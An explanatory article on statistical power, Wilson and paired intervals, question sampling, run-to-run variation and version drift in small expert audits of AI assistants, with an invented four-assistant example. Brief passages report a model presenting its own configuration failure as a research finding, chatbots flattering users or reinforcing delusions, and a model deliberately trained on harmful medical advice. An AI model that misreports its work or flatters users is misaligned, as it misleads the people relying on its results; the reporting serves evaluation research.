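# Statistical Power and Rater Disagreement in Small Expert Audits of AI Systems

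## What an expert audit of AI systems is and what its ranking claims

In an expert audit of AI systems, specialists in a field judge the answers that AI products give to a chosen set of questions. Doctors have audited chatbots that answer health questions, lawyers have audited legal research tools, and journalists have audited assistants that summarise the news. Most auditors ask each product a few dozen to a few hundred questions, and many publish a ranking at the end. Readers choosing a product will look at the ranking first, but it is also the part of an audit that chance can most easily change, because a change in two or three judgements can reorder products with similar scores.

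### The parts of an audit

An item is one question or case that the auditors put to every system they test. A system here means the underlying model together with the search tool, settings, interface and subscription tier that a customer would get on a given date, so the free and paid versions of one chatbot are two systems. A system's answer to an item may be a sentence, a legal memo or a finished chart. A rater (a person, or a model used as a judge) reads each answer and gives it a rating, such as "acceptable" or four out of five. The auditors then combine each system's ratings into a score, usually a percentage or an average, and sort the scores into a ranking.

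Each of these steps discards information. A score of 75% on 40 items doesn't show which ten answers failed, or whether a second rater would have failed the same ten. The ranking also discards the size of the gaps between systems, so a lead of one answer looks the same as a lead of twenty.

An automatically scored benchmark uses a program instead of a rater. The program compares each answer with a stored key, or runs the code that the model wrote and checks the result. This costs little, so designers can include thousands of items and several attempts at each, but every item must have an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale for comparing models over time.

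In a public preference vote, anyone can be a rater. On the website LMArena, for example, visitors vote on answers from competing models and need not know the subject. The votes measure which answers people liked, not whether a cardiologist or a tax lawyer would accept them.

These instruments can order the same two models differently. The software company Improvado compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and found that they tied on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, Fable led on an LMArena board with overlapping error bars, and Astra led on Epoch's index. None of these results has to be a mistake. Even within one index, the order depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 overall, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering.

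Expert audits stay small because expert time is expensive. Putting 40 questions to four systems produces 160 answers. At ten minutes per answer, one specialist needs about 27 hours to rate them, and having a second specialist rate them too doubles the hours. With 400 questions, one specialist would need nearly seven working weeks. Some organisations pay for larger audits than a hospital department or newsroom could afford. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, required hundreds of experts and, Epoch AI estimates, probably cost millions of dollars. For the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, human evaluators compare every piece of AI work with a paid professional's version, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* reports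 that the first round needed a panel of 40 judges.

### Why people run them: Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI publishes one of the most widely used benchmark indices, but has also graded models' work by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: benchmark designers often calibrate their tests against earlier models rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's researchers therefore gave models the work that Epoch's staff do and judged the results by the standard they expect of a colleague.

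The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Six models attempted each task once, without human help, each in its own workspace and with about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of checklist criteria that the work met, and 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over.

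A specialist can notice failures that a program would miss if it checked only whether a report or chart existed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

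Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in October. In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again none of the six met the employee standard, but this time the two leaders were 17 points apart, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two were level on Epoch's own index, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted that week in *AI #195*, and Astra was only three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. If the 17-point gap is real, hand grading revealed a large practical difference that the indices did not show, which is the best reason to run an expert audit.

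How much to trust the 17-point lead depends mainly on the size of the test. The October round had 11 tasks, and Epoch's summaries of it don't give the number of graders. If the November round was about as large and every task counted equally, dropping from 90% to zero on one task would lower a model's average by about eight points, and two such drops would account for nearly the whole gap. The lead also grew from zero to 17 points in under a month. Fable 5.2 may be much better at this work than Fable 5.1, but with one attempt at each of 11 tasks, scores would swing by several points even if neither model had changed.

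### Four ways in which a ranking generalises

Readers take a ranking as a prediction of how the systems will do on their own questions next week, rather than as a record of the systems' results on 40 questions one afternoon. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, accordingly treats a score as based on a sample of all the items, judges and occasions that the evaluators might have used. It opens with an example in which a colleague repeats a test of ten models the next day and the top two swap places, although the models are the same.

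The questions in an audit are a sample from a much larger set, and the ranking is meant to hold for that larger set. A different sample would give somewhat different scores. Difficulty alone has little effect on the ranking, because a hard question lowers every system's score. The order changes when a question suits one system, perhaps because its search tool finds the right page or its training data contained something very similar. Deliberate choices about which questions to include can also affect the ranking, even when there are good reasons for them. Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, and removing a task that one model passes and others fail narrows that model's lead.

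The ranking also generalises to other runs of the same question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a system that answers a question correctly on one run may answer it wrongly on the next. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web-programming project with an automatic coding benchmark, ran each task three times and called this a compromise between runtime and accuracy. Most readers of a results table never hear about preliminary runs, but the project reported that Fable 5.1 had completed around 95% of the tasks in them and then "got unlucky in the official run".

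The ranking can also depend on the raters. One specialist may pass an answer that another fails for leaving out a warning. If the same rater marks every system, general strictness lowers all the scores without changing their order, but a dislike of one assistant's long, cautious style can change it. In a Stanford AIMS Lab simulation of a long benchmark, disagreement between raters was the largest source of instability that evaluators could address, while the effects of items and prompt wording mostly cancelled out. With only 40 items, the peculiarities of individual questions are much less likely to cancel out, so it would be unwise to apply that result to small audits.

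Finally, readers use a ranking after the audit is over, when the systems may have changed. Providers replace models, adjust settings and change the sources that a product searches. New versions replaced both leading models between Epoch's two rounds. Results on the Remote Labor Index changed even faster. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and two other new models also scored higher than every agent in the earlier results. The old ranking may still be correct for the old systems, but it no longer helps people choose a system.

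An audit can produce the same ranking each time it is repeated and still be wrong. The AIMS Lab compares an unreliable test to a thermometer whose readings jump about, and a biased test to one that always reads two degrees high. If every available rater prefers confident prose to accurate prose, repeated audits will produce the same wrong ranking, and adding questions will not reveal the error.

### Standard errors, intervals and power

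To put a size on chance, statisticians imagine the auditors repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with fresh questions of the same kind. The scores would scatter. Sampling error is the difference between the score on the items used and the score on all the items they stand for, and the standard error is its typical size. For an average over *n* independent items it is

standard error = *s* / √*n*

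where *s* is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the result on a single item and the average. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. Over repeated samples, ranges built this way contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The range usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Mercor, a company that builds professional tasks with experts, publishes such margins beside the scores on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards. On its test of work in banking, law and consulting, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 ranks first with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. The ranges, 70.8 to 80.2 and 68.6 to 78.4, overlap substantially, so the margins give little reason to think that first place is secure.

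Two systems' intervals can overlap a little while the data still clearly favour one system, especially when both answered the same questions. The AIMS Lab's claim that overlapping intervals mark exactly the comparisons a leaderboard cannot support is therefore too strict as a rule. It is better to take the difference between the two systems on each item and build one interval around the average difference.

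Suppose Epoch's 17-point gap between the two models varied across the 11 tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or 17 points, on each side, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 34 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would run from about 7 to 27. Under either assumption, Fable 5.2 is probably the better model for Epoch's work, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

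Auditors who use an interval to decide whether two systems differ can report a difference that does not exist (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). With 95% intervals, false positives occur in about 5% of comparisons between equal systems. Statistical power is the probability that an audit detects a true difference of a given size. On the wider of the two assumptions above, an audit of 11 tasks would detect a true gap of 17 points only about half the time. Its minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that it would detect with 80% power, is about 23 points.

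An audit with low power tends to exaggerate the differences it detects. In an audit of that kind, only an observed gap above 17 points counts as a detection, so if the true gap were 8 points, every audit that detected it would report more than twice the real figure. A finding of "no significant difference" from such an audit also doesn't show that two systems are equally good.

The formula also misses any influence that is the same on every item, because it measures chance by the spread of results across items. If a single grader mildly prefers one model's style to the same degree throughout, all the differences shift by the same amount and the standard error does not change. The same is true of any effect of the date on which the auditors collected the answers. An interval based on the items alone therefore accounts for the choice of questions and part of the variation between runs, but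 not for the choice of rater or date.

### An invented audit of four assistants

An invented example illustrates these problems with one set of numbers. A team of specialists writes 40 questions in its field, such as drug interactions or tenancy law. The team asks four AI assistants, A, B, C and D, each question once within the same week. One specialist marks each of the 160 answers as acceptable or not.

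| Assistant | Acceptable answers out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 82.5% |
| B | 30 | 75.0% |
| C | 28 | 70.0% |
| D | 25 | 62.5% |

The team publishes the order A, B, C, D, which makes six claims, one for each pair of assistants. These claims differ considerably in strength. Eight answers separate A from D, but only three separate A from B, and two separate B from C. Readers of the table need to know whether the same order would recur if the team wrote 40 other questions of the same kind, asked the same questions again, gave the answers to another specialist, or repeated the audit three months later.

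## Choosing the questions and how many are needed

Suppose the invented audit covers drug interactions. Its 40 questions could represent everything patients ask a chatbot about their medicines in a year, every interaction in a national formulary, or the cases hospital pharmacists find hard. An assistant might do well on the patients' questions and badly on the pharmacists' cases, so the audit team should choose which population the questions will represent before writing them.

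*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a "super-population" of similar questions, and the usual standard error relies on that assumption. Some auditors don't need it. For example, a clinic whose website answers exactly 40 questions may only want to know how an assistant does on those 40. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, but variation between runs and between raters still does.

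*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider population of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a product for future questions needs the generalized accuracy, with its wider interval.

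### Random, purposive and adversarial choice

An organisation with a log of real queries can draw its questions from the log at random. Each query then has a known chance of selection, so the score estimates how often the assistant would satisfy a specialist across the whole log. The result applies only to the people and period the log covers.

A random sample also consists mostly of common types of query. If 2% of queries describe an emergency, a random sample of 40 has a 45% chance of including none. Auditors who care about emergencies can draw separate random samples of emergency and routine queries and report a score for each. If they also want an overall score, they can weight the two scores by each type's share of real traffic.

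Auditors outside the company usually have no log, so specialists pick questions that cover the topics they consider important. This purposive sampling is also common in larger tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found at least some purposive sampling, which it calls targeted sampling, in 55.2% of them and random sampling in only 17.1%. In 12.3%, the designers used only datasets that were easy to obtain.

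A purposive set can show that one assistant did better than another on questions that experts consider a fair cross-section. Extending that result to other questions relies on the experts' judgement, because question writers can share habits that real users don't have. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the contest wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

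*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers who use a non-random sample to discuss how this affects the generality of their conclusions. A confidence interval around a score from a purposive sample is still worth publishing, but readers should treat its width as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Adversarial questions are ones auditors choose because they expect assistants to fail them, such as questions with a false premise. One dangerous answer proves that the assistant can give dangerous answers, which may be all a safety team needs to know. But five failures on ten adversarial questions don't show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

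Searching for hard questions can also distort a ranking. If the team tries its draft questions on assistant A and keeps the ones A gets wrong, the audit will be biased against A relative to B, C and D, and no interval will account for that bias. Trying the drafts on an assistant outside the audit reduces the bias, but may still disadvantage any product that uses the same underlying model. A team that mixes the three methods can label each question with why it was included and report results on the adversarial ones separately.

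### Intervals for a single score

Most textbooks base their interval on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a share *p* of acceptable answers among *n* questions, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For assistant A, with 33 acceptable answers out of 40, this gives an interval of 71% to 94%. The formula gives clearly wrong results near 0% and 100%. An assistant with 39 acceptable answers gets an upper limit of 102%, and one with all 40 gets an interval of zero width, which would mean its true rate was known to be exactly 100%.

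An assistant that would give acceptable answers to 95% of all such questions has a 13% chance of passing all 40, so perfect scores are not rare in small audits. Whenever this happens, the formula gives an interval that excludes the true score. Less extreme results have the same problem because the formula estimates the spread from the observed score. A lucky sample near the top of the scale therefore produces a score that is too high and an interval that is too narrow.

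Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test how well confidence intervals work on small datasets. They generated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 questions from models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each type of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets gave worse results. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

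They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method looks for every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it works out the spread from each candidate true score instead of from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

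The extra terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep both limits between 0 and 100%. For 40 acceptable answers out of 40, the interval runs from 91% to 100%.

| Assistant | Score | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.5% | 71% to 94% | 68% to 91% |
| B | 75.0% | 62% to 88% | 60% to 86% |
| C | 70.0% | 56% to 84% | 55% to 82% |
| D | 62.5% | 47% to 78% | 47% to 76% |

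At these scores the two methods differ by only a few points, and both show that 40 questions give a very rough estimate of a score. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also chose the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores after simulating audits of 15 to 100 items, and he strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for Epoch AI's October round, which had 11 tasks.

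Miller instead recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem, but he has tests with many questions in mind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works well with thousands of questions. For a small expert audit, the Wilson interval is safer and takes no extra work.

### Comparing two assistants on the same questions

All four assistants answered the same 40 questions, so the team can compare them question by question. For A and D the results might look like this:

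| | D acceptable | D not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| A not acceptable | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The two assistants both passed or both failed on 26 questions, so those questions give no reason to prefer either. All the evidence about which is better comes from the other 14, the discordant items. A alone passed 11 of them and D alone passed 3.

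McNemar's test treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss, because A and D would be equally likely to win it if they were equally good. The p-value is the probability that 14 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3, in either direction. Of the 16,384 possible sequences, 940 split that unevenly, so p is about 0.057. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the audit has not shown that its first-placed assistant is better than its last.

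However, the exact test is conservative. With 14 discordant items, a split of 12 to 2 gives a p-value of 0.013 and a split of 11 to 3 gives 0.057. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when the split is 12 to 2 or more uneven, which occurs 1.3% of the time when the systems are equal. For small audits, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.035 for A's 11 to 3 lead over D, which makes the lead significant.

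Neither result is very stable. If a second specialist failed one of the 11 answers that put A ahead, the split would be 10 to 3 and the mid-p value would rise to 0.057. The table also contains five other comparisons, and testing several pairs at once calls for a stricter threshold.

The closer pairs cannot reach significance under the exact test. For a given lead, the p-value is lowest when the leader wins every discordant item, and even then a lead of five answers gives 0.0625 and a lead of three gives 0.25. Only assistants A and D are more than five answers apart, so the other five claims in the ranking would fail the test whatever the item-by-item results were.

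An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Arawjo found that a method by Bonett and Price worked best for paired pass/fail results, with better worst-case accuracy than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for pairs. The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary win to each side and two imaginary questions to the total, then applies the textbook formula to the differences. For A's 20-point lead over D in the sample, the interval runs from about 1 to 37 points. A is probably better than D, but the difference might be negligible or very large.

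Pairing helps most when the same questions are hard for both systems, because the shared difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The gain is much smaller in the invented audit. A and D agree only slightly more often than expected by chance, and pairing reduces the variance of their difference by about 18%.

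### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions that an audit needs in order to detect a true difference *δ* between two systems. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and with each question put to each system *K* times, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) / *K*) / *δ*²

*ω*² measures how much the gap between the systems' expected scores varies from question to question, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much each system's score on the same question varies between runs. In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9, scores don't vary between runs, and detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

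The formula also shows that repeated runs help only up to a limit. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for *ω*² and 1/6 for each *σ*², an audit of 40 questions with one run each can detect a difference of about 30 points. Ten runs per question would reduce that to about 17 points, but no number of runs would bring it below about 15, because the remaining variation comes from the questions. Grading the extra runs also takes specialist time that could go to extra questions or extra raters.

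For pass/fail marks and one run per question, auditors can work directly from the share of discordant items, *d*. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the paired formula as

*n* = (1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

With these marks, the bracketed term in Miller's formula equals *d* − *δ*², so the two formulas give nearly the same answer. The table shows how many questions the paired version requires.

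| Discordant items | 20-point difference | 10-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 155 | 626 |
| 30% | 56 | 233 | 940 |
| 40% | 76 | 312 | 1,253 |

An audit of 40 questions with 30% discordant items has a minimum detectable difference of about 24 percentage points, or nine to ten answers. This minimum is somewhat larger if the team uses the exact test, because the formula uses a normal approximation.

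Nobody knows *d* before the audit, but a pilot or an earlier audit of similar products can supply a rough value. The table shows that an error of ten percentage points in *d* changes the required number of questions by about a third. Auditors should choose *δ* by deciding what difference would change a user's choice of product. For advice on dangerous drug combinations, a difference of five percentage points might matter a great deal, and an audit of 40 questions would then be too small to detect it reliably.

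Even very large tests can be too small to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. Kotawala checked whether the tests behind two leaderboards had enough questions to detect each displayed gap with 80% power. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect. An expert audit with about 40 questions can't be expected to separate close competitors, although it may still identify a product that is far worse than the rest.

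### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question provides independent evidence. Specialists often write questions in groups, such as four questions about each of ten patients. If an assistant misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all four wrong, and the fourth failure adds little evidence beyond the first three.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance. For groups of *m* questions it is

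design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a group are. It is zero when questions in the same group are no more alike than questions from different groups, and one when every question in a group gives the same result. With four questions per patient and a *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 40 questions then carry as much information as 21 independent ones, and every interval should be about 38% wider. A's lead over D would run from roughly −5 to 44 points.

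When auditors compare two systems, the relevant correlation is between the systems' score differences within a group of questions, because shared difficulty cancels out here too.

Grouping can matter far more than this example suggests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on school mathematics problems made from templates by changing only the details. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so writing ten variants of each template instead of five would reduce the standard deviation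 by only about 2%.

Reading tests show the same problem to varying degrees. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one test, DROP, but increased it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. Coding tasks from the same software project are much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04 in Qiu's data, but even a weak correlation matters when many tasks come from each project. Forty tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

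Correcting for grouping after a small audit is difficult because a few groups contain too little information about how much groups differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors designed for grouped questions still gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. Qiu got better results by taking *ρ* from earlier results or from a separate pilot, but pilots with fewer than 15 source questions gave unreliable predictions. A team that can ask 40 questions will usually learn more from 40 patients with one question each than from ten patients with four each.

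### Preference judgements

Some audits ask raters which of two answers they prefer, instead of asking them to mark each answer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, expresses the lead of the preferred system as a margin *δ*, the amount by which its share of the votes exceeds one half. A system that wins 60% of the votes has a margin of 0.10. To detect a margin with 90% power, auditors need about

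*n* = 2.63 / *δ*²

judgements. A 60–40 preference therefore takes about 263 judgements, and a 55–45 preference about 1,050. The calculation leaves out ties and assumes that judgements are independent, so it gives a best case. Five raters who judge the same 40 pairs of answers produce 200 judgements, but they are reacting to the same texts, and the design effect applies to them as well.

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. In 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median margin was 0.32, and 26 judgements would be enough to detect it. Six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, and detecting it takes about 506 judgements. Lee thinks comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so close pairs may be more common elsewhere.

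He suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In his example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives a required sample of 731 judgements. But a pilot of 50 is too small to estimate the margin precisely. The Wilson interval around 56% runs from 42% to 69%, so the true margin could be large enough to detect with about 75 judgements, or it could be zero. It's safer to start from the smallest margin that would matter to users and use the pilot to find faults in the procedure.

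Lee proved that when all types of question are about equally informative, an auditor with a fixed budget can't do much better than dividing the judgements among them in proportion to how common each type is. Screening the types first and concentrating on the most informative ones helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the systems, and Lee found that Arena votes mostly didn't follow that pattern.

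Changing the questions helped more. MT-Bench is a curated set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit marking criteria. When Lee compared the same pairs of models on both platforms, the variance in preferences across prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena as on MT-Bench. He also reports that differences were detected more often with MT-Bench at both 50 and 100 judgements.

The evidence for larger margins on curated prompts is less consistent than Lee's summary suggests. Only 15 pairs of models had enough MT-Bench votes, and their median margin was 0.285, slightly smaller than the Arena figure. Curation also changes the population of questions. A team that keeps only the questions on which assistants differ clearly will find a winner sooner, but the measured lead will be larger than the one ordinary users would notice.

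### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing frames from a video, using 200 questions. Only the first method was right on 18 questions and only the second on 17, a difference of half a percentage point. With 35 discordant questions out of 200, the minimum detectable difference was 8.3 points. The 95% interval extends about six points either side of the observed difference, so either method could be several points better.

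The invented audit gives even less support for a claim of equality. If A alone was right on six questions and B alone on three, the exact p-value is 0.51, but that doesn't show that the assistants are equivalent. The interval for A's lead runs from −8 to 22 points. Bowyer and colleagues' simple Bayesian calculation for comparing two scores gives a probability of nearly 80% that A is better, so A is still the better choice for a user who has to pick one today at the same price.

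To claim that two assistants are equally good, auditors have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, then show that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that margin. This usually takes more questions than detecting a difference of the same size. If two assistants are truly equal and disagree on 30% of questions, an audit needs about 1,260 questions for an 80% chance that the interval stays within five points either way. An audit of 40 questions cannot meet that margin, because the Bonett–Price interval would extend more than six points in each direction even if both assistants passed and failed exactly the same questions.

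## Collecting answers from products that vary and change

An assistant can answer the same question differently because its model chooses words partly at random, because users have different settings, or because the provider has changed the product. To tell these causes apart, auditors have to ask some questions more than once, under more than one setting and on more than one date.

### Different answers on the same day

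Most products pick each word at random, using probabilities the model calculates, and one different word early in an answer can change the conclusion. Developers who reach a model through its API, which programs use instead of a chat window, can often reduce the randomness, but the answers may still vary. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on one cause that users can't control: the provider's servers process questions in batches, and a change in batch size can change the result.

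The simplest way to measure this variation is to ask each question twice on the same day and mark both answers. If an assistant passes a question with probability *p*, the two marks will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single mark. Half the share of questions whose two marks differ therefore estimates the average within-item variance.

Suppose assistant B in the invented audit always passes 24 of the 40 questions, always fails four, and passes the other 12 half the time. Its expected score is 30, as in the published table. Two runs would give different marks on about six questions, or 15%, so the within-item variance is 0.075. The total variance of a mark at a 75% pass rate is 0.1875, and the other 0.1125 comes from differences between questions. For *n* questions with *K* runs each,

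standard error = √((0.1125 + 0.075 / *K*) / *n*)

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to mark | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.2 |

Repeating the questions reduces only the 0.075 term, so with 40 questions the standard error stays above 5.3 points however many times each is asked. If specialists can mark 120 answers per assistant, asking 120 questions once each gives a much better estimate than asking 40 questions three times each.

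Repeated runs show whether the ranking would recur on the same 40 questions. Suppose assistant C always passes 22 questions, always fails six and passes each of the other 12 half the time, so its expected score is 28. If the team ran the audit again, C would finish ahead of B about 15% of the time and tie with it another 12%. Second and third place could therefore swap even if the questions, rater and products stay the same.

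Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses what he calls a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from one model as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. With two small open models and an AI judge, he found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability, and that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. But his judge sorted short chat replies into a few categories, and specialists marking long legal or medical answers may add far more noise.

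An audit team can run a null test by entering the same assistant twice under different labels, without telling the rater. If the two entries' scores differ by three answers, the procedure has produced a gap as large as A's three-answer lead over B between identical products.

### Interface, tier, search and location

A chat product can add hidden instructions, moderation filters and a search tool to the underlying model, and it may send some questions to a different model. Auditors often prefer the API because they can automate their questions, but its answers may not match what users see.

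*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat window. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with 14 opening prompts for each combination of model and route. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and two research assistants rated every reply for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or pushing back. ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the chat window, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models.

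ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o in both the chat window and the API. ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5 in the chat window, and the gap was considerably wider in the API. If two products had closer scores, switching between the chat window and the API could easily change which one ranked higher.

The choice of route also leads to disputes after publication. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims in February 2026, and counted 39 major errors in the first five months. OpenAI objected that consumers do not typically use ChatGPT through the API. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own retest.

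Google's retest is inconclusive because it changed several things at once. It used a different interface and possibly a different model, and it took place later, when Gemini's search could have found Full Fact's published articles. A fairer check would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day.

Whether a model reasons before answering can matter as much. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on a mixture of good and subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers to his test questions hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He deliberately trained the model to misbehave, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial products. Still, auditors who test a product with extended reasoning can't assume that their results hold for a free tier without it.

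The British consumer organisation Which? found that chatbots' answers to money questions depended on whether the question made clear that the user was in the UK. Accuracy also varied by language in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, with the gap concentrated in Hindi. Each day for two weeks, researchers gave six chatbots 150 new multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six regional services.

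To find out whether a setting matters, a team can ask a subset of questions twice under one setting and once under another. Suppose two runs on the free tier get different marks on 15% of questions, while a free-tier run and a paid-tier run get different marks on 30%. The 15% is run-to-run variation, so only the excess over it is evidence that the tiers differ. A team that can't run this comparison can test the version most of its readers use and limit its claims to that version.

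### Measuring version drift

Version drift is a change in a product's answers over time because the provider changes the model, its settings or its sources. The best-known early measurement is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On one of them, telling prime numbers from composite ones, the ranking reversed:

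| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Results on a medical licensing exam looked much steadier. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, with the June version correcting some errors and making new ones. In an audit of 40 questions, a change of that size would alter about five answers, which is more than A's lead of three over B. Some of the changes on the exam may be run-to-run variation, since Chen and colleagues don't report how often repeat runs of one version gave different answers. They do report this for a survey of opinions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the survey between March and June, while repeat runs of a single version differed on 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June), so most of the 27% was drift.

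In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to reading these results as lost ability. They argue that a model's capabilities come mainly from its long and expensive initial training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning changes how it behaves in response to a given prompt. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking whether numbers were prime, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

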